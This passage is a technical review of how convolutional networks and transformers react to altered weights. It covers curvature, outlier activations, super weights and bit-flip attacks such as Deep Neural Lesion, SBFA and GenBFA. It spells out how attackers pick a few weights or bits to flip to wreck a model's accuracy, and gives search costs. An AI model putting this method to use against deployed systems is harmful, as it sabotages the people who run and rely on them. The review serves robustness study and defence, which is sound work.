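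This happens only when the error is extreme. In a vector of 768 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, a single number has to reach about 48 to halve the others. Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight can easily produce an error that large, but flipping the sign of an ordinary weight produces a far smaller one. Many recent language models use a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It turns the damaged vector into about (0.02, −0.02, 0.04, 2.00), which shrinks the undamaged numbers just as much.

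Neither method protects the network from an extreme error. Batch normalization keeps the error in one channel, but the next convolution usually mixes all the channels, so the error spreads one step later and at nearly full size. For moderate errors, normalization makes little difference to the comparison.

The effect of an extreme value also depends on where the model normalizes. BERT normalizes at the end of each layer, which rescales the running sum that residual connections carry through the model. GPT-2 and most later language models normalize only the copy that goes into each attention or feed-forward module. In these models, an extreme value stays in the running sum, and normalization shrinks the other numbers in the input to every later block.

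ResNet-50 also has a running sum, but it applies ReLU after every addition, which turns large negative errors into zero. A transformer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward modules without applying ReLU to the sum. Replacing ReLU nearly doubled the share of vulnerable weights in Hong and colleagues' digit classifier, so a larger share of the weights whose outputs are added directly to a transformer's running sum should be vulnerable to exponent-bit flips. This prediction is extrapolated from a very small network and doesn't apply to 8-bit integer weights.

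### Curvature

In the second-order estimate, the damage from altering a weight depends on the curvature of the loss around it. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared curvature in the two architectures to explain why stochastic gradient descent trains convolutional networks well but transformers badly, while Adam trains both well. Stochastic gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, whereas Adam adapts the step size for each weight.

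The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 it has more than $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated its spectrum, the distribution of curvatures along the Hessian's main directions. Two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG16) and three transformers (a vision transformer and two sizes of GPT-2) had whole-network spectra that looked much the same.

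Each spectrum was divided by its tenth-largest value before plotting, so the plots compare shape and can't show which architecture has more curvature overall. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which Park and Kim found that attention produced more directions of negative curvature than convolution did, but of smaller magnitude. If that holds for curvature in general, an average altered weight should do less harm in a transformer.

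Transformers and convolutional networks differed clearly when Zhang and colleagues split each network into blocks and compared the blocks' spectra. A block was one convolutional layer, or one query, key, value, embedding or feed-forward matrix. They measured the difference between each pair of blocks with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, and averaged the distances over all pairs.

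| Network | Type | State | Average distance between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG16 | Convolutional | Untrained | About 0.1 each |
| GPT-2 | Transformer | Pretrained | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | Perceptron layers, no attention | Untrained | 34.9 |
| BERT | Transformer | Untrained | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | Transformer | Untrained | 83.2 |
| ViT-base | Transformer | Untrained | 286.4 |

A Jensen–Shannon distance normally can't exceed 1, so these values must be on some other scale and are comparable only with each other. They are also imprecise, since a version of the estimate that takes less compute gave 98.8 for BERT and 0.36 for ResNet-18. But in both versions, BERT's value is hundreds of times larger than ResNet-18's. Zhang and colleagues call this block heterogeneity.

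Most of the measurements come from untrained networks, while an attacker alters a trained one. Training reduces the differences. Pretrained GPT-2 is less than a quarter as heterogeneous as the untrained model, and ViT-base also became less heterogeneous during training. Pretrained GPT-2 is still nearly 190 times as heterogeneous as the untrained convolutional networks, so a difference probably remains between trained networks, but the table includes no trained convolutional network to confirm this.

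MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention, also has block heterogeneity. Attention therefore can't be the only cause, and a defender can't assume that a network without attention has uniform curvature.

Blocks with similar curvature can still differ in vulnerability. VGG16 has almost no heterogeneity in the table, yet Rakin and colleagues found its first layer far more vulnerable to bit flips than its last. They attacked a trained and quantized version, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Their flips also caused larger changes than curvature can describe.

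*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training pushes a network's Hessian towards a near-block-diagonal form, in which nearly all the curvature lies within small groups of weights. A group is usually the set of weights that feed one neuron, but in query and key matrices it is the weights of one attention head, one of several copies of attention that run in parallel. Weights in different groups hardly interact, so altering several groups does roughly the sum of the damage that each change would do alone.

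Zhang found this form in small perceptrons and in transformers but didn't check convolutional networks. A convolutional network's matrices are much smaller than those of a transformer with the same number of weights, so the pattern might emerge only in a convolutional network too large to train at reasonable cost. The spectra of the convolutional layers did look alike, but individually those layers may contain less of the network's total curvature. If the rest lies in interactions between layers, scoring weights individually would miss more in a convolutional network than in a transformer.

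### Query weights and value weights

Ormaniec and colleagues derived the Hessian of a single attention layer, then checked the result on an untrained one-block GPT-2 model. The Hessian entries for the query matrix were about a hundred times smaller than those for the value matrix.

Curvature differs between the value and query blocks because the token vectors enter their calculations a different number of times. It grows with the square of the vectors' scale in the value block, while in the experiment it grew with about the fifth power in the query block. Token vectors contain small numbers at the start of training, which makes the fifth power much smaller than the square. At a scale of 0.2, the square is 0.04 and the fifth power is 0.00032, a ratio of 125, though other factors also affect the curvature.

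When Ormaniec and colleagues removed softmax, the function that turns comparison scores into attention shares, the query and value entries became similar in size. Putting layer normalization before the attention module, as most current language models do, brought the growth rates of the two blocks closer together. The hundredfold gap may therefore be smaller in a trained model with layer normalization in that position.

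The derivation also shows that the curvature of the query weights is zero when every token puts all its attention on a single other token, and can be large when attention is spread widely. Suppose a query gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0. Softmax converts these scores to attention shares of 99.995% and 0.005%. If an error lowers the first score by 1, that token's share stays above 99.98%, so the loss hardly changes and the curvature is close to zero. But an error that lowers the score by 20 swaps the two shares, so nearly all the attention goes to the wrong token.

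Curvature is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a large change to a query weight. It suggests that small errors do less harm in query matrices than in value matrices, but this may not hold when a bit flip makes a weight enormous.

Word frequency also makes curvature uneven. Zhang cites work that traces part of the unevenness in the output layer to imbalanced data. According to a formula in the thesis, the curvature for the weights that produce one word's score is proportional to an average of $p(1-p)$ times a term for the input, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the word. If a common word has a probability of 5% and a rare one 0.005%, and their inputs are alike, the curvature for the common word is about 950 times as high. An error in the rare word's weights may therefore go unnoticed unless it makes the word far more likely. ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced,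 so classifiers trained on it have much less of this unevenness.

### Why size is a poor guide

Uneven curvature can upset a ranking of weights by size, but when curvature is equal, flipping the sign of the larger weight does more harm. Suppose weight A is 0.9, weight B is 0.2, and both have a curvature of 2. The estimated harm from a sign flip, $2w^2H$, is 3.24 for A and 0.16 for B, or about twenty times as much for A.

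If A is instead in a query matrix with a curvature of 0.02, while B stays in a value matrix with a curvature of 2, the estimate for A falls to 0.032. B's estimated damage is then five times A's, although B is less than a quarter of A's size. In general, a weight with a hundred times the curvature of another can do the same estimated damage at a tenth of the size.

Block heterogeneity widens the differences between weights without making the average weight more or less dangerous. This makes a well-informed choice of weights more effective and a poorly informed one less effective. Uneven curvature biases a ranking by size, but it doesn't bias the search by Frman and colleagues in that way, because their search measures accuracy directly.

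The curvature of the loss with respect to a weight depends largely on the weight's input. A weight $w$ with input $x$ affects its neuron only through the product $wx$, so if $h$ is the curvature with respect to the neuron's sum, the curvature with respect to the weight is $H = x^2h$. The estimated change in loss from a sign flip is then $2(wx)^2h$. Averaged over many inputs, this estimate depends on how much the weight contributes to the sum. Transformers have some huge inputs, and a modest weight that multiplies one of them can matter more than the largest weight in the network.

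### Outlier activations

An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes an input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a tiny number of activations in language models are far larger than the rest, in some cases 100,000 times larger. Their values stay largely the same whatever the input, so they act much like biases, and they draw attention towards the tokens on which they occur. Sun, Chen and colleagues also studied massive activations in vision transformers.

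Kovaleva and colleagues had earlier found a related pattern in BERT. Each token's vector in BERT-base has 768 coordinates, and layer normalization had unusually large scaling factors and biases in two of them in most layers. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in those two coordinates.

To test whether the model depended on these coordinates, they zeroed the scaling factor and bias for a coordinate in all twelve layers, 24 weights in total. They then measured the loss on masked words, which BERT-type models learn to fill in. Raising $e$ to the power of this loss gives a perplexity.

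| Model | Weights zeroed | Loss | Perplexity on masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 2.30 | 10 |
| BERT-base | 24, worst coordinate | 3.33 | 28 |
| BERT-base | 48, both outlier coordinates | 4.53 | 93 |
| RoBERTa | None | 1.99 | 7 |
| RoBERTa | 24, worst coordinate | 5.23 | 187 |
| RoBERTa | 48, both outlier coordinates | 7.85 | 2,566 |

Zeroing the same number of weights at random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.04 in these two models. *BERT Busters* claims in its text that 24 weights raise RoBERTa's loss almost fourfold, but the published measurements show a fourfold rise only for 48 weights.

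Which coordinate mattered more depended on the task. After training BERT-base further on a test of sentence similarity, Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing one outlier coordinate lowered the score by 23.4 points, while zeroing the other lowered it by 4.4. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the drops were 2.2 points for the first and 22.2 for the second. Zeroing both lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points across nine test sets. An attacker who ranks weights on one task may therefore choose badly for another, even in the same model.

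The model could also learn to do without the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both coordinates before the further training, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. Two published copies of BERT-base had their outliers in different positions, so the architecture doesn't determine where the critical weights are. An attacker would need to know the particular trained copy.

These experiments changed at least 24 weights in each of the two models. They show that a transformer can depend on very few of its weights, but not that it can depend on just one.

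### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from a model with billions of them could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions to the level of guessing. They called such weights super weights and gave a method for finding them without a data set. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary for a wider audience, calls the outliers that go with them "super activations".

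Super weights are mostly in the second large matrix of the feed-forward part, which narrows the vector before it is added to the running sum. A super weight multiplies a large input and produces an outlier activation, which the residual connections carry to later blocks. The weight's importance comes from the product $wx$, as in the formula above.

Layer normalization may be one reason why removing an outlier does so much harm. Normalizing the vector (1, −1, 2, 100) leaves a gap of 0.05 between the first two numbers, and a model with such an outlier learns to work with small gaps. If someone zeroes the weight that produces the 100, the vector becomes (1, −1, 2, 0), and the gap after normalization grows to 1.79. The ordinary coordinates are then about 38 times as far apart as those the next layer was trained on. Real models have much longer vectors and learned scaling factors, so this example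 only illustrates a possible mechanism.

When a few weights hold most of the influence, the worst single change does more harm and the average one does less. Cui and Wang (2024) found in *Cherry on Top* that, across several model families and sizes, a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence on performance, while the vast majority has very little. A random change to a language model will nearly always hit an unimportant weight.

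Convolutional networks also depend on a handful of critical weights, since two sign flips were enough to ruin ResNet-50. We can't tell from these two findings which architecture depends on such weights more, because Yu and colleagues zeroed weights while Galil and colleagues flipped their signs.

### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the pruning experiment on ten language models. For five of them, they zeroed weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on four-choice school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

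| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Perplexity rose sharply in all five models, and in Mistral-7B a single weight was enough to cause this. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, although its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. To answer a question correctly, a model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than each of the three wrong ones, which a model too damaged to write coherently can sometimes still do.

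In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the feed-forward output matrices. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy on the science questions changed by less than half a point. Zeroing was harmless even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the largest weights reached 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

From this, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the super-weight effect doesn't apply to every language model. Their experiment supports only the claim that choosing the largest weights doesn't reliably find super weights. They didn't search the five unaffected models for weights that produce outlier activations, so those models may have super weights in other positions. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has the same basic design as Llama-3-8B, which collapsed when they zeroed three weights. Searching it for outlier activations would be an obvious next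 test.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the critical weights in the two OLMo models were found. The researchers identified them by size according to the methods section, but took their positions from Yu and colleagues according to the results. If the methods section is right, searching by size found the critical weights in two models and failed in five.

Another experiment ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes. Nine weights, spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, appeared for every passage, so the spikes come from the trained model and not from particular texts. The experiment didn't test how much damage removing each of the nine would cause.

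Smaller changes to a group of such weights can also ruin the model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of what they classed as super weights, and accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, the level expected by chance. In this kind of training, the weights changed by about 8% on average. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%, although they ran that control only once. An attack might therefore not need to zero critical weights or flip their signs if it can alter enough of them together.

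## Do sensitivity scores find the critical weights in transformers?

Frman and colleagues did not test transformers, but Galil and colleagues have applied one way of choosing weights to both architectures. Their method, Deep Neural Lesion, scores each weight and flips the signs of the highest-scoring ones. SBWS finds its targets by measuring accuracy instead, so these results can't show that SBWS would work on a transformer. They do show whether a low-compute score that finds critical weights in convolutional networks also finds them in transformers.

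### Scoring by size, and with one extra pass

The simpler of their two scores is the weight's size, $|w|$. An attacker sorts the weights in the first ten layers by size and flips the signs of the largest. The attacker needs no data and never has to run the network.

Ranking weights by size assumes that the curvature $H$ in the estimate $2w^2H$ is about the same for all candidates. Galil and colleagues expect curvature to be roughly constant within a layer, especially in early convolutional layers. But the method ranks weights across ten layers, and block heterogeneity makes it doubtful that curvature is equal across a transformer's layers.

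The second score adds information from one forward and one backward pass. The attacker feeds the network a random input (noise for an image model, random tokens for a language model), adds up the outputs, and computes the gradient $g$ of that total with respect to each weight. The score is

$$S(w) = |w| + \left|\,wg + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2H\,\right| \qquad\text{with } H \approx g^2$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores about 0.6, while a smaller weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2 scores 1.08 and ranks higher.

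The score is a rule of thumb more than an estimate of damage. It uses the total of the outputs on random noise instead of the loss, and its second term describes doubling a weight rather than flipping its sign. For small values of $wg$, doubling and flipping give the same ranking. Galil and colleagues compared the combined score with its parts and found that some image models were vulnerable to a curvature score but not to a size score, and others the reverse.

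### Why the kernel rule stops at convolutions

For convolutional networks, Galil and colleagues allow at most one flip per kernel. For example, a small edge detector might compute $2a - 2b$ from two neighbouring pixels, which gives zero on a patch of even brightness. Flipping the sign of the first weight gives $-2a - 2b$, which responds to brightness instead of edges. Flipping the second weight as well gives $-2a + 2b$, which restores the edge detector with its output reversed.

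A second flip in the same kernel undoes much of the first because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and the large weights in an edge detector have opposite signs. In MobileNetV3-Large, a compact convolutional classifier, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip to a kernel that already had one lowered the reduction to 47%, while putting it in a different kernel raised the reduction to 94%.

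Galil and colleagues drop the rule for language models. The coordinates of a token's vector have no spatial order, so we have no general reason to expect adjacent ones to be alike. Two flips that feed the same neuron can still cancel each other out, but the attacker has no simple rule for predicting when.

### Five vision transformers and 43 convolutional networks

Two sign flips chosen by the one-pass score removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, while two chosen by size removed only 6.6%. The paper's results for larger numbers of flips are inconsistent. Eight flips chosen by size removed 99.7% of ResNet-50's accuracy in one table and 40.8% in another.

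Galil and colleagues report that 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips. Their model-by-model results show 42 such classifiers with either sensitivity score, a difference that barely affects the conclusion.

Five of the 48 models are vision transformers, and all five lost more than 65% of their accuracy after ten flips. Averaged over one to ten flips, attacks using the size score removed 93% of the vision transformers' accuracy and 58% of the convolutional networks'. The averages were 89% and 60% with the one-pass score. The extra pass therefore gained little overall, although Galil and colleagues describe it as significantly stronger. It made the attack on ResNet-50 much stronger but weakened the one on EfficientNetV2-S, where the average reduction fell from 49.5% to 7.5%.

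The table compares the vision transformers with convolutional networks of roughly the same size.

| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Size score, 1 flip | Size score, average of 1–10 flips | One-pass score, average of 1–10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16 | Transformer | 6 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Convolutional | 5 | 23.1% | 88.4% | 91.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 5 | 23.0% | 71.2% | 84.2% |
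| ViT-Small/16 | Transformer | 22 | 63.4% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| ViT-Small/32 | Transformer | 23 | 71.2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 26 | 6.7% | 31.8% | 99.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Convolutional | 29 | 5.4% | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 | 97.2% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 88 | 45.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RegNetY-16GF | Convolutional | 84 | 3.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
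| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 89 | 0.7% | 15.5% | 23.3% |

In all three size groups, choosing weights by the size score did more damage to the vision transformers than to the convolutional networks. Block heterogeneity would suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that restricting the search to the first layers leaves less heterogeneity to distort the ranking. Another is that the heterogeneity measurements describe small changes to mostly untrained networks, while the attacks make large changes to trained ones.

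The comparison measures how well each score finds critical weights, and only indirectly how fragile a network is. ResNet-50 looks fairly robust when flips are chosen with the size score, but a single flip chosen with the one-pass score removed 99.4% of its accuracy. ConvNeXt-Base may have equally critical weights that neither score found.

For four of the five vision transformers, both scores gave almost identical results at every number of flips, probably because the size term made up most of the sum. The exception was ViT-B/16, where the first flip removed 97.2% of the accuracy under the size score and 17.2% under the one-pass score. However, the network's accuracy before the attack was 84.5% in one set of results and 85.1% in the other, so the two sets may come from trained copies with different weights.

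A network's vulnerability can depend as much on its trained weights as on its architecture. Galil and colleagues also attacked Mask R-CNN, an object detector built on a ResNet-50. Flipping the sign of one weight in the ResNet-50 part, chosen by magnitude, cut the detection score by 97%, compared with a 6.7% drop for the ResNet-50 classifier.

Galil and colleagues also don't report which parts of the vision transformers the flips hit. The first layer of a vision transformer is usually a convolution that turns image patches into vectors. If the largest early weights are in that layer, the attack may have damaged the network's one convolution and left the attention weights untouched.

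The older search by Rakin and colleagues transferred less well to transformers. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, five flips from that search removed 99.7% of ResNet-50's accuracy but only 30.1% of ViT-B/16's. Ten flips removed 90.9% of ViT-B/16's accuracy, while five flips chosen by weight size removed 99.3%.

### Text classifiers below chance

Galil and colleagues also tested BERT, which Frman and colleagues had left out, and its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The three tasks were to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

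| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Average reduction | Implied accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MRPC | 87.8% | 75.8% | 21% |
| BERT | QNLI | 90.4% | 79.8% | 18% |
| BERT | SST-2 | 93.2% | 82.4% | 16% |
| DistilBERT | MRPC | 84.8% | 75.2% | 21% |
| DistilBERT | QNLI | 86.1% | 78.7% | 18% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 91.2% | 83.1% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | MRPC | 91.2% | 70.0% | 27% |
| RoBERTa | QNLI | 92.2% | 75.4% | 23% |
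| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 94.3% | 77.4% | 21% |

The averages cover attacks with 10 to 100 flips, in steps of 10, so we can't infer the effect of one or two flips from them. The paper also gives no random control for these models.

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, is hard to believe. All three tasks have two possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. A model that scores 16% is wrong far more often than that, and reversing its answers would give 84%. Sign flips could in principle reverse a classifier's output, but it would be odd for this to happen in all nine cases and on average over ten attack sizes. Galil and colleagues may have computed the reduction differently here, or counted some outputs as invalid. The experiment still suggests that their scores find weights that matter in BERT-type models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

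### Three reasoning models and 50 questions

The language-model tests are easier to interpret. Galil and colleagues attacked three models that write out their reasoning: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 50 competition mathematics problems and checked the final answers. The table shows how much of the original accuracy each attack removed, with the number of sign flips in brackets.

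| Model and accuracy before | Weights eligible | Size score | One-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78% | First five blocks | 100% (2) | 100% (4) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All layers | 100% (7) | Under 90% (up to 100) |
| Qwen3-4B, 86% | First five blocks | 2.3% (30) | 95.3% (28) |
| Qwen3-4B | All layers | 100% (14) | 95.3% (4) |
| Nemotron Nano, 94% | First five blocks | 100% (32) | 100% (17) |
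| Nemotron Nano | All layers | 93.2% (87) | Under 90% (up to 100) |

The damaged models didn't make near misses. With two flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated one sentence offering help with the solution, over and over.

Fifty questions are enough to show that a model has collapsed, because a model that gets none of them right almost certainly has a true accuracy below about 6%. They are too few to measure small effects. Qwen3-4B lost 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 flips in its first five blocks, which is a loss of one question out of the 43 it had answered correctly.

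The same limit applies to the random controls. After 27 random sign flips in the first five blocks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 70%, four questions below its undamaged score. After 100, Qwen3-4B scored 80%, a loss of three questions, and Nemotron Nano scored 92%, a loss of one. Galil and colleagues think that random flips do somewhat more harm here than in image models, and that errors may compound as a model writes. Their data can't support that, because a model's score may vary by three questions without any attack. Nemotron Nano's reduction of 93.2% is only possible if the undamaged model answered 44 questions correctly in that run, not the 47 it answered in the main one. The controls do show that the choice of weights matters, because 100 random flips left two of the models almost intact.

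The two flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B were in the output matrices of two different experts, both in early layers. Yu and colleagues found most super weights in the same type of matrix. Few tokens pass through either expert, but Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged experts corrupt the vectors of some tokens in the prompt and that attention then passes the corruption on to later tokens.

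Their evidence for this route comes from a separate run in which they flipped an exponent bit in one expert. Only 4.14% of tokens passed through that expert, and the first few words of the answer avoided it, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. However, the flip made the weight non-finite, and a single prompt token that passes through such a weight can spoil every later attention average that includes that token. The run therefore demonstrates the route for a non-finite weight, but not for an ordinary sign flip.

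### Are early layers the right place to look?

Galil and colleagues search only the early layers because this works very well in some convolutional networks. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in the later layers. Flipping the five largest weights in the whole network removed 0.39% of its accuracy, while flipping only the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

Like Frman and colleagues, Galil and colleagues argue that every later layer can amplify an early error. If ten layers can each enlarge an error by at most a factor of 1.5, the error can grow by at most $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 times. Real layers may shrink the error instead. An earlier version of their paper presents the argument only as motivation, not as proof that early layers are the best target.

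ShuffleNetV2 also suggests a simpler explanation. Weight size isn't comparable across layers, and limiting the search to early layers excludes large late weights that happen not to matter. If so, the restriction mainly corrects a flaw in the size score, and whether it helps depends on where a network's large but harmless weights are.

The language models fit this better than they fit a general rule about depth. Restricting the eligible layers reduced the number of flips needed for Qwen3-30B-A3B from seven to two, and Nemotron Nano also collapsed sooner. For Qwen3-4B, the restriction made the size score almost ineffective. All 30 flips were in the first five blocks, where an error has the most layers left to pass through, yet the model answered only one fewer question correctly. With every layer eligible, 14 flips were enough to make it answer every question incorrectly.

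*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), a paper on single-bit attacks, found that the location of critical bits also varied between models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of them were in one feed-forward output matrix near the start of the model. With that matrix excluded, the search still found 18 single-bit flips that each ruined the model, mostly in the same type of matrix in the neighbouring layer. In Gemma3-12B, the critical bits clustered in layers 11 to 17, so a search of only the first five blocks would miss that cluster.

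Targeting early layers is therefore a good first guess for transformers, but it isn't reliable, so protecting only the first few blocks may leave some critical weights exposed.

### Why exponent flips say little about selection

Galil and colleagues also tried flipping the top exponent bit of the chosen weights. One such flip in the first five blocks reduced all three reasoning models to 0%. But a single random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%, so choosing the weight by score produced only three more wrong answers out of 50. That difference is too small to show whether the scores find critical weights better than chance.

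Flipping a weight's top exponent bit can enlarge or shrink the weight. If the weight has a magnitude of 2 or more, that bit is already 1, so the flip clears it and shrinks the weight almost to zero. A size score picks the largest weights, and a slight difference in magnitude around 2 can determine whether the attack enlarges them or nearly zeroes them.

This may explain the erratic results on image classifiers. Ten exponent flips removed 99.9% of ResNet-18's accuracy but only 37.4% of EfficientNet-B0's, while ten sign flips removed more from EfficientNet-B0 (95.8%) than from ResNet-18 (70.6%). Activation functions that suppress negative numbers may also have limited some of the damage.

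After ten exponent flips, the reported drops in accuracy for the text classifiers BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on MRPC all work out to a final accuracy of 31.6%. This suggests that each model gave the same answer for every pair of sentences.

### One flip or three

Guo and colleagues designed their attack to avoid such extreme values. They allow a flip only if the altered weight stays between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. The score multiplies the gradient by the largest change that a single permitted flip can cause:

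$$\text{score} = |g| \times \max_b |\Delta w_b|$$

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.5, stored in FP16. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which the rule forbids. Flipping its sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, the largest permitted. With a gradient of 0.02, the weight's score is 0.02.

Guo and colleagues use the sensitivity score only to make a shortlist. They compute gradients on 200 examples, take the 100 highest-scoring flips, then try each one separately and measure accuracy on 100 examples. To save time, they skip the rest of a layer once its remaining gradients are too small to yield a flip that would make the shortlist. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569. On one A100 processor, the search took about 12 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 18 minutes for one with 14 billion, with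 most of that time spent on the trials.

In tests of seven BF16 language models on SST-2 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the best single flip reduced accuracy to 0% in every case. The sensitivity score alone was also fairly accurate, since between 8 and 53 of the 100 shortlisted flips would each have reduced a model's MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model's output matched it exactly, so a model that writes nonsense scores 0% on a four-choice test, which is worse than guessing. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions that evaluators usually score by comparing the probabilities of the options. On that test, the flips found with MMLU left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 32% and Qwen3-8B at 41%, so both models were badly damaged but still slightly better than guessing.

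The reported figures are the best of three runs, and the same examples seem to have been used both to pick the worst flip and to measure its effect. This exaggerates small effects but can't make a harmless flip appear to cause a fall from 77% to 0%. A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with random flips under the same range rule, without which we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the choice of weight. The rule prevents absurd values, but in a layer with one very large weight the permitted range is wide, and a flip could turn an ordinary weight into a second outlier.

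*AttentionBreaker* makes a slightly weaker claim for its search algorithm, GenBFA. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) report in *BitFlipScope* that three flips reduced an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0%. GenBFA first looks for a sensitive layer, then perturbs subsets of that layer's weights to narrow down the vulnerable ones. This broadly resembles the group search by Frman and colleagues and is the closest thing to a test of their approach on a transformer.

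| Attack | Model | Number format | How it chooses weights | Accuracy and flips | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Lesion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Floating point | Size, first five blocks | 78% to 0%, two flips | Sorting the weights |
| SBFA | Qwen3-14B | BF16 | Gradient times permitted change, then trials | 77% to 0%, one flip | 18 minutes on one A100 |
| SBFA | Gemma3-12B | INT8 weights only | The same | 64% to 4%, five flips | Repeated rounds of gradients and trials |
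| GenBFA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8-bit | Layer sensitivity, then subsets of weights | 67.3% to 0%, three flips | Repeated trials on subsets |

Guo and colleagues present their single flip as an improvement on GenBFA's three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SBFA could alter the high-precision tensors as well as the 8-bit weights. In separate tests limited to the 8-bit weights, one flip still ruined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of the model. So a single flip can be enough in an 8-bit model of this family, but the two attacks have not been compared under the same conditions.

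### Results that depend on the number format

The exponent results depend on the format almost entirely and don't apply to INT8 weights, which have no exponent bits.

The single-flip results depend partly on whether the attack can reach tensors that were not quantized to 8 bits. When Guo and colleagues restricted the attack to 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. When they also allowed flips in the biases and normalization weights, which the quantization software leaves in a higher-precision format, one flip was enough in all 14. Gemma3-12B is the clearest example. With only its 8-bit weights exposed, seven flips left it at 43% on SST-2. With the higher-precision tensors also exposed, one flip took it from 98% to 0%.

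Quantization also reduced the number of critical flips. The MMLU shortlists contained between 8 and 53 flips that could each ruin a model on their own in BF16, but no more than two for any model with 8-bit weights.

Sign flips depend less on the format, although a single bit can reverse a sign in floating point but not in two's-complement integers. This matters for the ImageNet comparison because Galil and colleagues label the same figures as 8-bit results in one place and full-precision results in another. The full-precision label is more plausible, since the attack reverses signs with one bit.

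### How far the selection carries over

Fairly simple scores can find critical weights in every transformer that these researchers attacked, but no single method suits them all. The size score needed two flips for one language model and 32 for another. The extra pass reduced the flips needed for Qwen3-4B from 14 to 4, but it made the search of all layers worse for the other two models. The best layers to search also differed between models. An attacker could try several variants to learn which suits a model, but that requires running the model, and the main attraction of the size score is that it doesn't require this.

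Finding the critical weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends heavily on the score, and size is a poor one. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the model's feed-forward output matrices and saw almost no effect. Nemotron Nano, which NVIDIA derived from the same model family, kept working until Galil and colleagues had flipped the signs of 32 weights chosen by size. Yet Guo and colleagues found 52 single-bit flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that each pushed its MMLU accuracy below the level of random guessing.

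Gradients alone can also fail to find the critical weights. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Almalky and colleagues, who flipped 500 sign bits chosen by gradient in Qwen-1.8B, and the model still scored 94% on SST-2. SBFA ruined the same model with one flip. SBFA can also flip bits other than the sign, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, but it does show that one failed attack isn't enough to call a model robust.

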